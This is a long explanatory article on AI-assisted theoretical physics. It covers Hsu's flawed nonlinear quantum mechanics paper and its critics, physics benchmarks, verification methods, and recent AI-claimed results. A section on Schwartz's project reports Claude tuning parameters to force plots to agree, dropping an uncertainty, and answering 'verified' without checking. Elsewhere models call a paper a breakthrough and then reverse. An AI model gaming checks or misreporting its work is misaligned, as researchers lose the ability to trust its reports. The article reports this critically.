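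In the 1980s the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg studied theories in which the Hamiltonian H depends slightly on the state Ψ. A simple example adds the term λ⟨O⟩O to H. O is a measurable quantity, ⟨O⟩ is its expectation value (the average result of measuring it on many systems in the state Ψ), and λ sets the strength of the effect. A change in Ψ alters ⟨O⟩, which alters how Ψ evolves.

Such a term could conflict with relativity by allowing faster-than-light signals or by making predictions depend on how a physicist divides spacetime into successive moments. Observers in relative motion divide it differently, and in relativity their choices are equally valid. A theory that gives the same predictions for every choice is called covariant.

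Around 1990, Joseph Polchinski and Nicolas Gisin showed that Weinberg's nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics allow faster-than-light signals. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran later proposed a version designed to avoid such signals, so the subject was still open to research.

Hsu came back to the subject by chance while testing how well LLMs understood his old papers, including *Locality and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Ho and Hsu, 2014). That paper argued that nonlinear terms generally entangle distant systems almost instantly, linking them so that neither has a definite state of its own. Hsu recounted on his podcast, *Manifold*, that GPT-5 summarised the paper correctly and then offered to use a method that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed in the 1940s to show why a nonlinear theory can't be independent of how spacetime is divided into moments. GPT-5 stated this conclusion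 before it did any of the mathematics. When Hsu asked for the calculation, the reply contained the equation at the centre of his later paper.

### The test GPT-5 proposed

A slice of spacetime is all of space at one moment. In Tomonaga and Schwinger's method, a slice can bulge, so that it lies slightly later in some places than in others. If two points, x and y, are too far apart for light to connect them, a physicist can push the slice forward a little at x and then at y, or in the opposite order. In a covariant theory, both orders must lead to the same state, a requirement called the integrability condition.

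In ordinary linear theory it reduces to

[H(x), H(y)] = 0

where H(x) is the part of the Hamiltonian located at x, and the brackets stand for H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x). The condition holds if quantities at points that light can't connect give the same result in either order, a property called microcausality.

GPT-5's equation includes a nonlinear term N. It also allows for the fact that a push at y changes the state, which may change N at x:

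[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

Here δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x caused by a small push at y. None of the critics disputes this algebra.

Hsu applied the test to three nonlinear terms. The first, a local form of Weinberg's term, λ⟨O(x)⟩O(x), makes the Hamiltonian at x depend only on an expectation value at x. It passed, provided that microcausality holds. The second, which makes the Hamiltonian at x depend on expectation values throughout space, failed. The third, from Kaplan and Rajendran's model, uses expectation values only from earlier points that could have influenced x without exceeding the speed of light. A referee had asked for an analysis of this model, which also failed the test.

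Weinberg's term was the awkward case, since Gisin and Polchinski had already shown that it causes problems with relativity. Hsu argued that it violates microcausality after all. He reasoned that no single operator evolves every state in a nonlinear theory, so microcausality could hold at one moment and fail later. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri objected that this argument shows only that microcausality need not survive, whereas Hsu's paper concluded that it doesn't.

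### What the test detects

Oppenheim (2025) made a simpler main objection in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* by comparing Hsu's three nonlinear Hamiltonians with linear ones of the same form. In the table, O and P are measurable quantities at a point, and G(x, y) is zero unless an influence from y could have reached x without travelling faster than light. The integrals add up the contributions from all points.

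| Type of Hamiltonian | Linear version | Nonlinear version | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | ∫ O(x) | ∫ ⟨O(x)⟩ O(x) | Pass |
| Nonlocal | ∬ O(y) P(x) | ∬ ⟨O(y)⟩ P(x) | Fail |
| Nonlocal, with a delay | ∬ G(x, y) O(y) P(x) | ∬ G(x, y) ⟨O(y)⟩ P(x) | Fail |

Replacing an operator with its expectation value makes the theory nonlinear but never changes the result. The result depends on whether the Hamiltonian is local, meaning that each part of it involves only one point. Hsu calculated only the nonlinear cases. Both of the cases that failed were also nonlocal, so it was easy to blame the nonlinearity.

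Kajuri added that the two kinds of nonlocal Hamiltonian fail for different reasons. In the linear versions, the operators at x and y do not commute, so their order matters. In the nonlinear versions they do commute, but a push at y changes an expectation value that the Hamiltonian at x depends on. Kajuri therefore still saw some use for the test as a way to expose nonlocality hidden in how a Hamiltonian depends on the state.

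### How a nonlinear theory sends a signal

Gisin and Polchinski's argument needs an entangled pair and a measurement, and the integrability condition includes neither. In Oppenheim's example, Alice and Bob each hold one particle of a pair in the singlet state:

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

If both measure vertical spin, they always get opposite results, but neither can predict which. Let Z be Bob's vertical spin, which is +1 for up and −1 for down. He gets each result half the time, so

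⟨Z⟩ = ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0.

Suppose Bob's particle has the Hamiltonian λ⟨Z⟩Z, Weinberg's term. At first ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so the Hamiltonian is zero and nothing happens. If Alice then measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's must point down. That makes ⟨Z⟩ equal to −1, so his Hamiltonian immediately becomes −λZ, however far away he is.

This change alone doesn't carry a message, because a Hamiltonian proportional to Z leaves a spin that points straight up or down unchanged. But Alice can send one by choosing which direction to measure. If she measures along an axis halfway between vertical and horizontal, Bob's spin then points one way or the other along that axis, with ⟨Z⟩ equal to +1/√2 or −1/√2. His Hamiltonian rotates the spin about the vertical, clockwise in one case and anticlockwise in the other. After a quarter turn, the spin has the same component in both cases, 1/√2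 ≈ 0.71, along the horizontal direction perpendicular to Alice's axis.

If Bob now measures in that direction, he gets +1 with probability (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 85 per cent. If Alice had measured vertically, or not at all, the probability would have been 50 per cent. With a hundred pairs he could easily tell what she had done, and if she were far enough away, he would know before light from her could reach him. In ordinary quantum mechanics his Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state, and the probability is 50 per cent whatever she does.

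The integrability condition compares smooth evolution in two orders. Alice's measurement is a sudden change that the Hamiltonian doesn't describe, so a theory can satisfy the condition and still allow her to signal.

### Diósi's proof and where the critics differ

Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest who has worked on nonlinear quantum theories since the 1980s, focused on Hsu's claim that microcausality breaks down. His *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) argues that microcausality survives, and he later gave a more general proof in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026).

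Once somebody specifies the starting state, ⟨O⟩ is just a number that varies with time in a definite way. The Hamiltonian then behaves like any ordinary Hamiltonian that varies with time. It produces an evolution operator U that is unitary, which means that its counterpart U† exactly undoes it, so UU† = 1. If A and B are quantities at x and y, their later versions are U†AU and U†BU, and

[U†AU, U†BU] = U†[A, B]U.

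If A and B commute at the start, the right-hand side is zero, so they still commute later. A different starting state gives a different U, but the same equation holds for each U. Microcausality does not require a single U that works for every state, although Hsu was right that none exists.

A push at y changes ⟨O(x)⟩ by an amount proportional to the expectation value of [H(y), O(x)], which is zero by microcausality. The extra terms in GPT-5's equation therefore vanish, and a theory with a local nonlinear term satisfies the integrability condition.

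Hsu had also appealed to his 2014 result about instant entanglement. Diósi says this result is correct for the nonlocal terms in the older paper but doesn't apply to local ones. Ho and Hsu had stated the relevant exception themselves. They found that two distant, unentangled regions influence each other unless the nonlinear term splits into one part that depends only on the first region and another that depends only on the second. The local Weinberg term splits this way for unentangled regions.

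Oppenheim and Diósi agree that local nonlinear terms pass the test, that Hsu's argument about microcausality fails, and that the faster-than-light signals need both entanglement and measurement. But Oppenheim holds that Weinberg's theory violates relativity, so the test should have ruled it out. Diósi thinks the test gives the right result, because the equation is covariant, and that Hsu was wrong to overrule it. He attributes the signals to adding collapse, the sudden change of state at a measurement, to a covariant equation. Much of their disagreement is about whether "covariant" should describe the equation alone or the equation together with its rule for measurements.

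An older example could have helped Hsu check whether his result was right. In 1978, Kibble built field theories whose Hamiltonians depend on local expectation values, and he argued that they obey relativity and are local. His argument for locality covered only disturbances described by a unitary operator, which leaves out measurements like Alice's. The arXiv version of Hsu's paper does not cite Kibble. Hsu had asked several models whether anyone had already published his conditions, but he was checking that the result was new.

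In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) side with the critics on the integrability condition. They consider the argument that nonlinear theories typically violate it rebutted, and they give locality of the Hamiltonian as the criterion. They argue that their own nonlinear theory of gravity avoids faster-than-light signals because a measurement changes the state only where light from the measurement could have arrived. Gisin and Polchinski's conclusion therefore also depends on an assumption about measurement.

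Fedida and Kent's work also casts some doubt on Hsu's result for Kaplan and Rajendran's model, which Kajuri had considered potentially the most important result in Hsu's paper. Fedida and Kent's nonlinear term also depends on the past, as Kaplan and Rajendran's does, but they calculate that it passes the test because a push at y can't change anything in the past of x. The two theories define the state differently, so this calculation doesn't settle whether Hsu's result is correct.

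### Hsu's replies and what he disclosed

In a comment under Oppenheim's post, Hsu suggested that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, since Kaplan and Rajendran's model failed them. He added that the question was worth revisiting because physicists were still proposing nonlinear theories. Both points are fair, but neither explains why linear theories also fail the conditions.

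In the podcast episode, released later that December, Hsu was less certain than he had been in the paper. The paper had stated that microcausality "cannot be consistently maintained" in a nonlinear theory, but he now called the assumption "questionable" and thought there were still open questions. He rejected the suggestion that AI had fooled him. Hsu's *How useful is AI for research?* (February 2026) still presented GPT-5's suggestion as the core of a peer-reviewed paper and did not mention the criticism, though it did warn readers about conceptual mistakes that an AI presents persuasively.

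Hsu had a better answer to another of Kajuri's objections. In the 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that Tomonaga and Schwinger's method fails in spacetimes of more than two dimensions, because there is generally no unitary operator connecting the states on two arbitrary slices, even for a field without interactions. Kajuri thought this might invalidate the whole paper, but was not surprised that GPT-5 had missed it, since few physicists know the result. Hsu replied that the problem arises when a slice moves a long way, while his condition concerns only tiny movements. Other physicists still use the method, and Fedida and Kent adopt it as a simplifying assumption.

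Hsu did not disclose in the paper that an AI had proposed its central test. In the acknowledgements, he wrote that he had used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", and took full responsibility for the content. But in the abstract of a companion essay about the project, he wrote that the main idea came from GPT-5 and that the three models had helped to "generate the finished paper".

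A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit's post about the case, thought that this difference might break the journal's rules, but Oppenheim praised Hsu's openness. Anyone can trace where the idea came from only because Hsu published his prompts. Hsu had also tried to post the companion essay in arXiv's AI section. arXiv accepted the physics paper but told him that the essay was unsuitable, and he suspected that an AI filter had made that decision.

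### How the error got past so many checks

Hsu had taken more care over verification than most authors do. In his method, one model proposes a step and another, or a fresh copy of the same one, looks for mistakes. The checking prompt asked the model to act as a world-class theoretical physicist and review every equation and step of the reasoning. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds. He also had Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI research assistant, check the work, and it agreed with the results.

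The method did catch some errors. The models had suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, a more rigorous branch of the subject that Hsu did not know well. When he passed the idea between models, their answers kept conflicting, and after studying that branch he decided the suggestion was wrong. He regards continued disagreement between models as a strong warning, and agreement as a weaker sign that a result is right.

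The models' agreement was misleading, probably because their checks were not independent. If five independent checkers each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a mistake, all five would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But Hsu's checkers had been trained on much of the same literature, and he asked them to look for faults in the derivation. A model could correctly confirm every line of the derivation without checking whether GPT-5's equation distinguishes linear theories from nonlinear ones.

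Oppenheim later asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the finished paper. None of them found the error until he pointed them towards it. Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 correctly said that the paper contributed nothing new, but it missed the fault in the test. It told him he had "landed on the crux of the issue" only after he had explained the objection.

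Stronger models have replaced all three, so these results don't show what a current model would find. Repeating the experiment now would not be a reliable test either, because Oppenheim's critique has been public for a year and a newer model may have been trained on it.

Oppenheim calls papers like Hsu's "science slop", meaning work that "looks plausibly correct and technically competent but isn't", and that does not advance understanding. "Slop" usually also implies little effort, which fits this case less well because Hsu spent considerable time on the project. Commenters on Woit's blog disagreed about whether to call the paper nonsense. One thought the word was too harsh and not what Oppenheim had meant. Another defended it because the paper claims to show one thing but uses a criterion for something else.

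The case also does not show that physicists should keep AI out of their papers. Oppenheim used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his critique and simulate a round of peer review, and Diósi thanked an AI assistant for helpful discussions. Hsu warned in the companion essay that non-experts, including PhD students, would probably use AI to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output". His paper suggests that experts can also produce subtly incorrect work with AI, particularly with a method they seldom use.

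The paper had much of what a referee looks for. Its central equation was correct, it cited Gisin and Polchinski, and its author had worked on the subject before. Few physicists know Tomonaga and Schwinger's method well enough to notice a misuse of it. Most already believe that nonlinear quantum mechanics conflicts with relativity, so the conclusion gave them no reason to look for a mistake.

Applying the test to a linear theory as a control would have exposed the fault. A theory with the nonlocal Hamiltonian ∬ O(y)P(x) is linear but still fails the test, as a few lines of calculation show, so failing can't be evidence that nonlinearity is to blame. The referee asked for one more example, but Kaplan and Rajendran's model is nonlinear like the other two, so its failure only made the wrong explanation look stronger.

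## How can sound AI-assisted physics be recognised?

The models that checked Hsu's paper in 2025 were much weaker at physics than today's. In spring 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published, so it could not have memorised the answer. The model got the problem wrong but did better than he expected. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems, and that by the time the collection was ready, one model could solve almost all of them.

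### What models can calculate

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 50 problems from 11 areas of theoretical physics. According to the paper, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. Some contributors took results from their own notes, but more often they altered a published calculation so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. For example, one problem is to calculate a quantity for black holes in four dimensions that an earlier paper had calculated in five. One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to adapt it.

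The team tested agents, which are LLMs that can run programs and use other tools on their own. It graded only the final answers, which it had converted into numbers that were hard to guess, so the grading didn't depend on another LLM's opinion of the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each agent took each version of the test only once, so a difference of two or three problems means little. Weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have noticed, such as using the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem.

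Astra initially scored nearly 90 per cent. The team then showed it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Its responses attributed the mistakes to the human solutions, and the contributors checked and confirmed this in every case but one. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin had written one of the faulty answers. These corrections are believable because the specialists who made them had no reason to want their own answers to be wrong. The team had less reason to recheck the answers on which Astra and the humans agreed, but two separate calculations rarely produce the same wrong number by chance. The one problem Astra did miss required an equation that would generate a given curve. Its solution involved a play on the wording, and no other model solved it either.

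Older tests made models look much worse at physics than they were, largely because the tests were faulty. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, review 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The model had made a real physics error on only 12 of them. On 95, the model was right and the grader was wrong. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the other 143, the question or the official answer was defective.

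This does not mean the model was right 238 times, because a defective question may have no right answer. The review also left out questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about 21 per cent of attempts. Some of these failures came from using correct physics where it did not apply. In three attempts at one problem, the model copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity.

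All these tests give the model a well-defined question. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, comes closer to research. Its 56 tasks come from projects that 42 physicists carried out themselves. The agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give a student, and has to find the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it passed only 46 of its 168 runs. The physicists' own papers scored 96 per cent on average on the criteria that applied to them, so the standard was achievable.

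When experts reviewed Astra's failed runs, they found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48 per cent and poor physical judgement in 34 per cent. They seldom found a lack of knowledge. A typical failure was circular verification, in which the agent's check relied on the same wrong assumption as its result, so it could not expose the mistake. Anyone judging AI-assisted work therefore needs to examine how the author checked it.

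### A formula for gluons

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of thorough checking. Four academic physicists and a co-author writing on behalf of OpenAI studied the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to collide and come out in a particular way. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its motion. Physicists had often presumed that the simplest part of the amplitude is zero when only one gluon has minus helicity.

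The usual argument for this depends on choosing a reference direction, and the paper shows that the choice fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This alignment is possible only with complex-valued momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions, so the result does not directly describe laboratory collisions.

The paper gives the amplitudes for up to six gluons, where the formula has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a much simpler formula that covers any number of gluons in one special case, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. The researchers checked the formula by hand against an established method that is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, the standard way to calculate amplitudes. They also confirmed that it has several properties any correct amplitude must have.

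One of these is Weinberg's soft theorem, which dictates what happens as the energy of one gluon falls to zero. With four gluons, the check takes only a few lines. Picture the momentum of each gluon as an arrow in a plane. Let s₁₂ be +1 if the turn from arrow 1 to arrow 2 is anticlockwise and −1 if it is clockwise, and likewise for the other pairs. Leaving out some standard factors, the amplitudes for three and four gluons are

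A₃ = s₁₂

A₄ = ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄).

The theorem requires A₄ to become ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) × A₃ as gluon 4 loses its energy. Because momentum is conserved, the arrows must add up to zero. Once arrow 4 has shrunk to nothing, the other three form a triangle, and going round a triangle means turning the same way at every corner. So s₂₃ = s₁₂, and

A₄ = ½(s₁₂s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄) = ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) × s₁₂,

as the theorem requires. If A₄ had a minus sign where it has a plus, it would have failed.

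This check is useful because physicists derived the theorem long before the new formula, and a wrong formula would probably violate it. A chatbot's assurance that it has reviewed every step is not an independent check of this kind. In March a follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity.

### Schwartz's project with Claude

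*Vibe physics* describes the two weeks in December 2025 that Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, spent testing whether Claude could do a whole research project if he told it what to do only in words. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. When electrons and positrons collide, physicists can describe the shape of the debris with a single number, the C-parameter. The standard approximation stops working at one point in the distribution of this number, and the project was to fix the approximation there.

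Claude Opus 4.5 did all the calculations. After three days it had a 20-page draft with convincing equations and plots that matched what he expected. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. For a plot with uncertainty bands, Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

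The AI's reports of its own checks were also unreliable. It would answer "verified" without having checked anything. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that the formulas agreed with simpler calculations, it produced documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. One program calculated the new result by multiplying the old result by a correction factor, so the two agreed when the factor was 1, whether or not the physics was correct.

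The worst mistake was in the formula on which the whole paper depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first, and it took him hours to confirm the error. He then took Claude through the field's standard checks, such as whether the result is independent of an arbitrary energy scale that the method introduces, and whether it agrees with simpler calculations where those are valid. Every check exposed more bugs. He also had GPT and Gemini review Claude's calculations. Agreement among the three was a good sign, but he found a few places where all of them had missed the same terms.

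The correct final plot looks much like the faked one, so a reader could not have told which was correct from the figure alone. Schwartz, however, had gone through the calculation himself and knew which tests it had to pass. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI. In the acknowledgments, he states that he directed the work and validated the calculations, that Claude performed them, and that he is responsible for all of it. Confidence in the result still depends heavily on his checking, but the paper makes new predictions, and a follow-up project is comparing them with experimental data.

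### Yang–Mills theory and black holes

Schwartz could check everything Claude did, but nobody has yet fully understood a proof about Yang–Mills theory that OpenAI announced in October 2026. The theory dates from 1954 and underlies the accepted description of the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions agree very well with collider data, but no one had proved that a consistent quantum version exists mathematically in four dimensions. There is a $1 million prize for proving that it does and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved existence for the pure theory, which has gluons but no quarks, while the mass gap remains unproved.

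Before publishing the proof, OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, but it also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (formal verification). So the committee did not have to look for gaps in the logic and could concentrate on the definitions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were comparing these definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

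Lausson (2026) reported growing pressure to release the proof in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The committee published the Lean code on 10 November and confirmed that it passed the computer check. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), the committee's members acknowledged that they had used AI to work through the code and did not fully understand the proof.

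In a later statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stricter tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work that the proof relies on.

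A simpler example shows how a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Suppose someone announces a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, but has accidentally defined "prime" in Lean as "odd". Lean would accept the proof, because infinitely many pairs of odd numbers do differ by two. Only a person who reads the definition would notice the mistake.

Critics also dispute OpenAI's description of the result. They point out that the official statement of the prize problem rules out this kind of "weak existence" proof, and Huxiu reports their complaint that OpenAI exaggerated by presenting the result as half of the problem. If they are right, OpenAI overstated the significance of a correct theorem. Lean can't detect exaggeration in an announcement because it checks only the theorem.

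In November Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) presented two more results, from Claude Fable 5.2. The first concerns a theoretical universe called anti-de Sitter space. Stephen Hawking and Don Page discovered in 1983 that when such a universe is full of hot gas and reaches a critical temperature, it suddenly turns into one containing a black hole. Physicists can translate this into a quantum theory without gravity, but they did not know whether the change is also abrupt there. They had known since 2003 which calculation would settle the question, but nobody had finished it because it was so laborious. Claude divided the work among copies of itself, which did each step independently and compared their answers, and it found that the change is abrupt in the quantum theory too.

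The second result applies to a universe with only two dimensions of space, where physicists look for an upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole. Claude borrowed a method from the mathematics of packing spheres, found the exact limit and proved that it cannot be lowered. Lean confirmed the proof. The first result has weaker support, since copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, but its question is precise enough for an outside group to repeat the calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

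### What each check leaves open

The first four checks in the table are in rough order of how strongly they can show that a result follows from its assumptions. Experiment comes last because it instead tests whether those assumptions describe nature.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The theorem follows from its definitions | Whether the definitions match the announced claim or describe nature |
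| Independent recalculation | Separate calculations give the same answer | Mistakes and assumptions that the calculations share |
| Known limits and symmetries | The result agrees with established physics where they overlap | Whether it is right anywhere else |
| Numerical tests | The result matches a simulation for the values tried | Other values, faults in the simulation, and adjustments that force a match |
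| Experiment | A prediction agrees with a measurement | Faults in the apparatus, and other theories that predict the same thing |

Formal verification is the strictest of these, but it is seldom available in physics. Hugging Face, whose *physics-intern* project builds a physics agent, says that theoretical physics is not formalised enough to rely on systems like Lean. Physicists often use approximations and limits whose mathematical basis nobody has worked out, and a computer can't check a step that nobody can state exactly. Even where formal verification is possible, it can't establish what a result means. Lean would presumably have accepted the central equation in Hsu's paper, since his critics accepted its algebra, but he would still have misinterpreted it.

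Two calculations can share a blind spot, as the models that checked Hsu's paper probably did. Suppose, for illustration, that each calculation has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong independently, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers. The chance that both go wrong and give the same number is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that both contain the same mistake because both rely on the same source, this shared mistake is about 2,000 times as likely as a coincidence. A third calculation from the same source would hardly help. A recalculation by a different method, or by someone with different training, is therefore stronger evidence than the approval of several chatbots.

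Checking known limits is a good way to expose wrong results, but it can't prove that a result is right. Even the invented theory in which gravity is the memory of space passes one such check, simply because its formula contains Newton's law. The gluon formula is far more convincing because it meets several requirements at once that aren't obvious from its form, and because it was also compared with a complete calculation.

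Numerical tests are the easiest to fake, even by accident. Users of a Reddit forum for physics done with LLMs have described chatbots that slip an adjustable parameter into a theory, get a suspiciously good fit to the data and then call the theory a work of genius. Readers should ask whether the author fixed every value before comparing the theory with the data.

Experiments can go wrong too, as OPERA's neutrinos showed. They are also usually slow, although AI may speed some up. At Yale, Logan Wright's group lets Claude collect the data and control the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that an experiment can produce a week's worth of human work in one night. This works because a computer controls all the experiment's inputs and records all its outputs, which is not true of most physics experiments.

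Readers who can't repeat any of these checks can still ask who did them. After the physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons described how AI had tackled a serious, publishable problem, readers sent in their own claimed discoveries. The physicist's reply was titled "Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong". That is harsh, but there is some sense in it. In each of the four cases above, people with a professional reputation to lose announced the result and described how they or others had checked it. For most amateur theories, readers have only the word of the author and the chatbot that the theory is right.

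### Why quantum gravity is hard to judge

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while quantum mechanics describes the other forces. A theory of quantum gravity would have to combine them. Its effects should become strong only at about the Planck energy,

√(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. CERN designed its Large Hadron Collider to reach 14 TeV, which is nearly a thousand trillion times less. A ring's radius has to grow in proportion to its energy if the magnets stay the same, so the collider's radius of 4.3 km would have to become roughly 400 light years. Physicists have proposed indirect tests, but none has produced much yet.

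A theory of quantum gravity can be free of contradictions, agree with every measurement so far and still be wrong. String theory, the most popular candidate, allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, and nobody knows whether ours is one of them. Marcela Carena, director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, says that theories have to be tested against nature, because even a perfectly consistent one may not describe it (Chang, 2026, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times article).

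Huxiu quotes Daniel Harlow, who works on black holes and quantum gravity at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that nobody can give you a Lean certificate for the theory of quantum gravity. In his field, most of the work is finding out what to do. He may have finished 95 per cent of the work before he can start calculating, so the calculations that AI now does so well are a small part of the job.

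On 25 November 2026, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI posted a paper claiming to have a quantum theory of gravity. The acknowledgments credit GPT-6 Astra with help on several calculations and proofs over some months. OpenAI's leaders shared the paper online, where it attracted enormous attention. The next day, Oppenheim (2026) replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the author is a serious physicist but the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory.

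The paper uses canonical quantisation, which starts with general relativity and turns its variables into quantum operators. Oppenheim's first objection is that the method is ambiguous. In classical physics a position x times a momentum p is the same as p times x, but in quantum mechanics the two differ by iħ. The same starting point can therefore lead to different quantum theories, depending on the order in which a physicist writes the operators. The finished theory is also not guaranteed to reproduce general relativity at large scales. Attempts to quantise gravity in this way stalled in the 1980s, and Oppenheim found that the new paper sidesteps some of the old problems and assumes away or does not mention the rest.

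Oppenheim has a rival theory in which gravity is not quantum, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Huxiu reports similar criticisms from other physicists, who went through the paper and found that it either leaves the hardest steps for later or assumes their results. One of these steps is proving that the theory has the symmetries of general relativity.

The paper also calculates the entropy of black holes, for which physicists have had a formula since the 1970s. Matching the formula is a reasonable test of a new theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is correct. The formula comes from theory, since nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, and competing approaches to quantum gravity also reproduce it. Specialists therefore have to argue about the paper point by point, which takes far longer than checking a proof in Lean, and they may never agree.

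The lack of experimental tests attracts amateurs to unified field theories. A German physicist counted papers on these theories on Zenodo, an open repository, and found that their number had grown more than 300-fold in two years. Such counts include all sorts of papers, but the subject suits chatbots very well because experiments are unlikely to refute the theories.

### Has AI made a major discovery in physics?

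Most physicists who have commented publicly say that AI agents have not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues agree, and they think they know why models that calculate so well have not made one. Before there is a calculation to do, somebody has to construct a theory, ask an interesting question about it and make that question definite. In their experience, agents that have to come up with new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. When a problem proves too hard, agents are also not good at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. The team stresses that these are impressions it can't quantify.

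Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents of a kind that had succeeded with open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than they had in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is the closest thing to an exception. Mathematicians had lacked a proof for decades, and Gross's committee speaks of "remarkable developments". But many physicists were unmoved, because collider experiments had convinced them long ago that the theory works. One wrote on X that the proof merely tidied up for extremely mathematical people. Whether it counts as a major discovery in physics depends on how much physics gains from a proof of something physicists already relied on.

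Schwartz is more enthusiastic about what AI can do, but he makes no such claim for his own project. He thinks his paper may be the most important he has written, for its method rather than its physics. He considers LLMs creative but says they lack taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. He expects that to change soon, and predicted that models would reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoc by about March 2027. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) quotes his talk to young physicists: "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not."

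Other theorists who use the tools every day have mixed experiences. In the comments on Woit's *HEP-TH and AI*, one called Zohar found AI extremely useful for numerical work but had not seen it produce an interesting idea. Zohar wrote that talking to it about deep conceptual questions is a colossal waste of time in 99 per cent of cases. Martinec agreed that it has no physical intuition, but its output had surprised him once or twice. John Sous, one of the leaders of the Yale study, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He calls building a model to explain something confusing "very artistic", and says it is not yet clear whether AI can carry out research from beginning to end.

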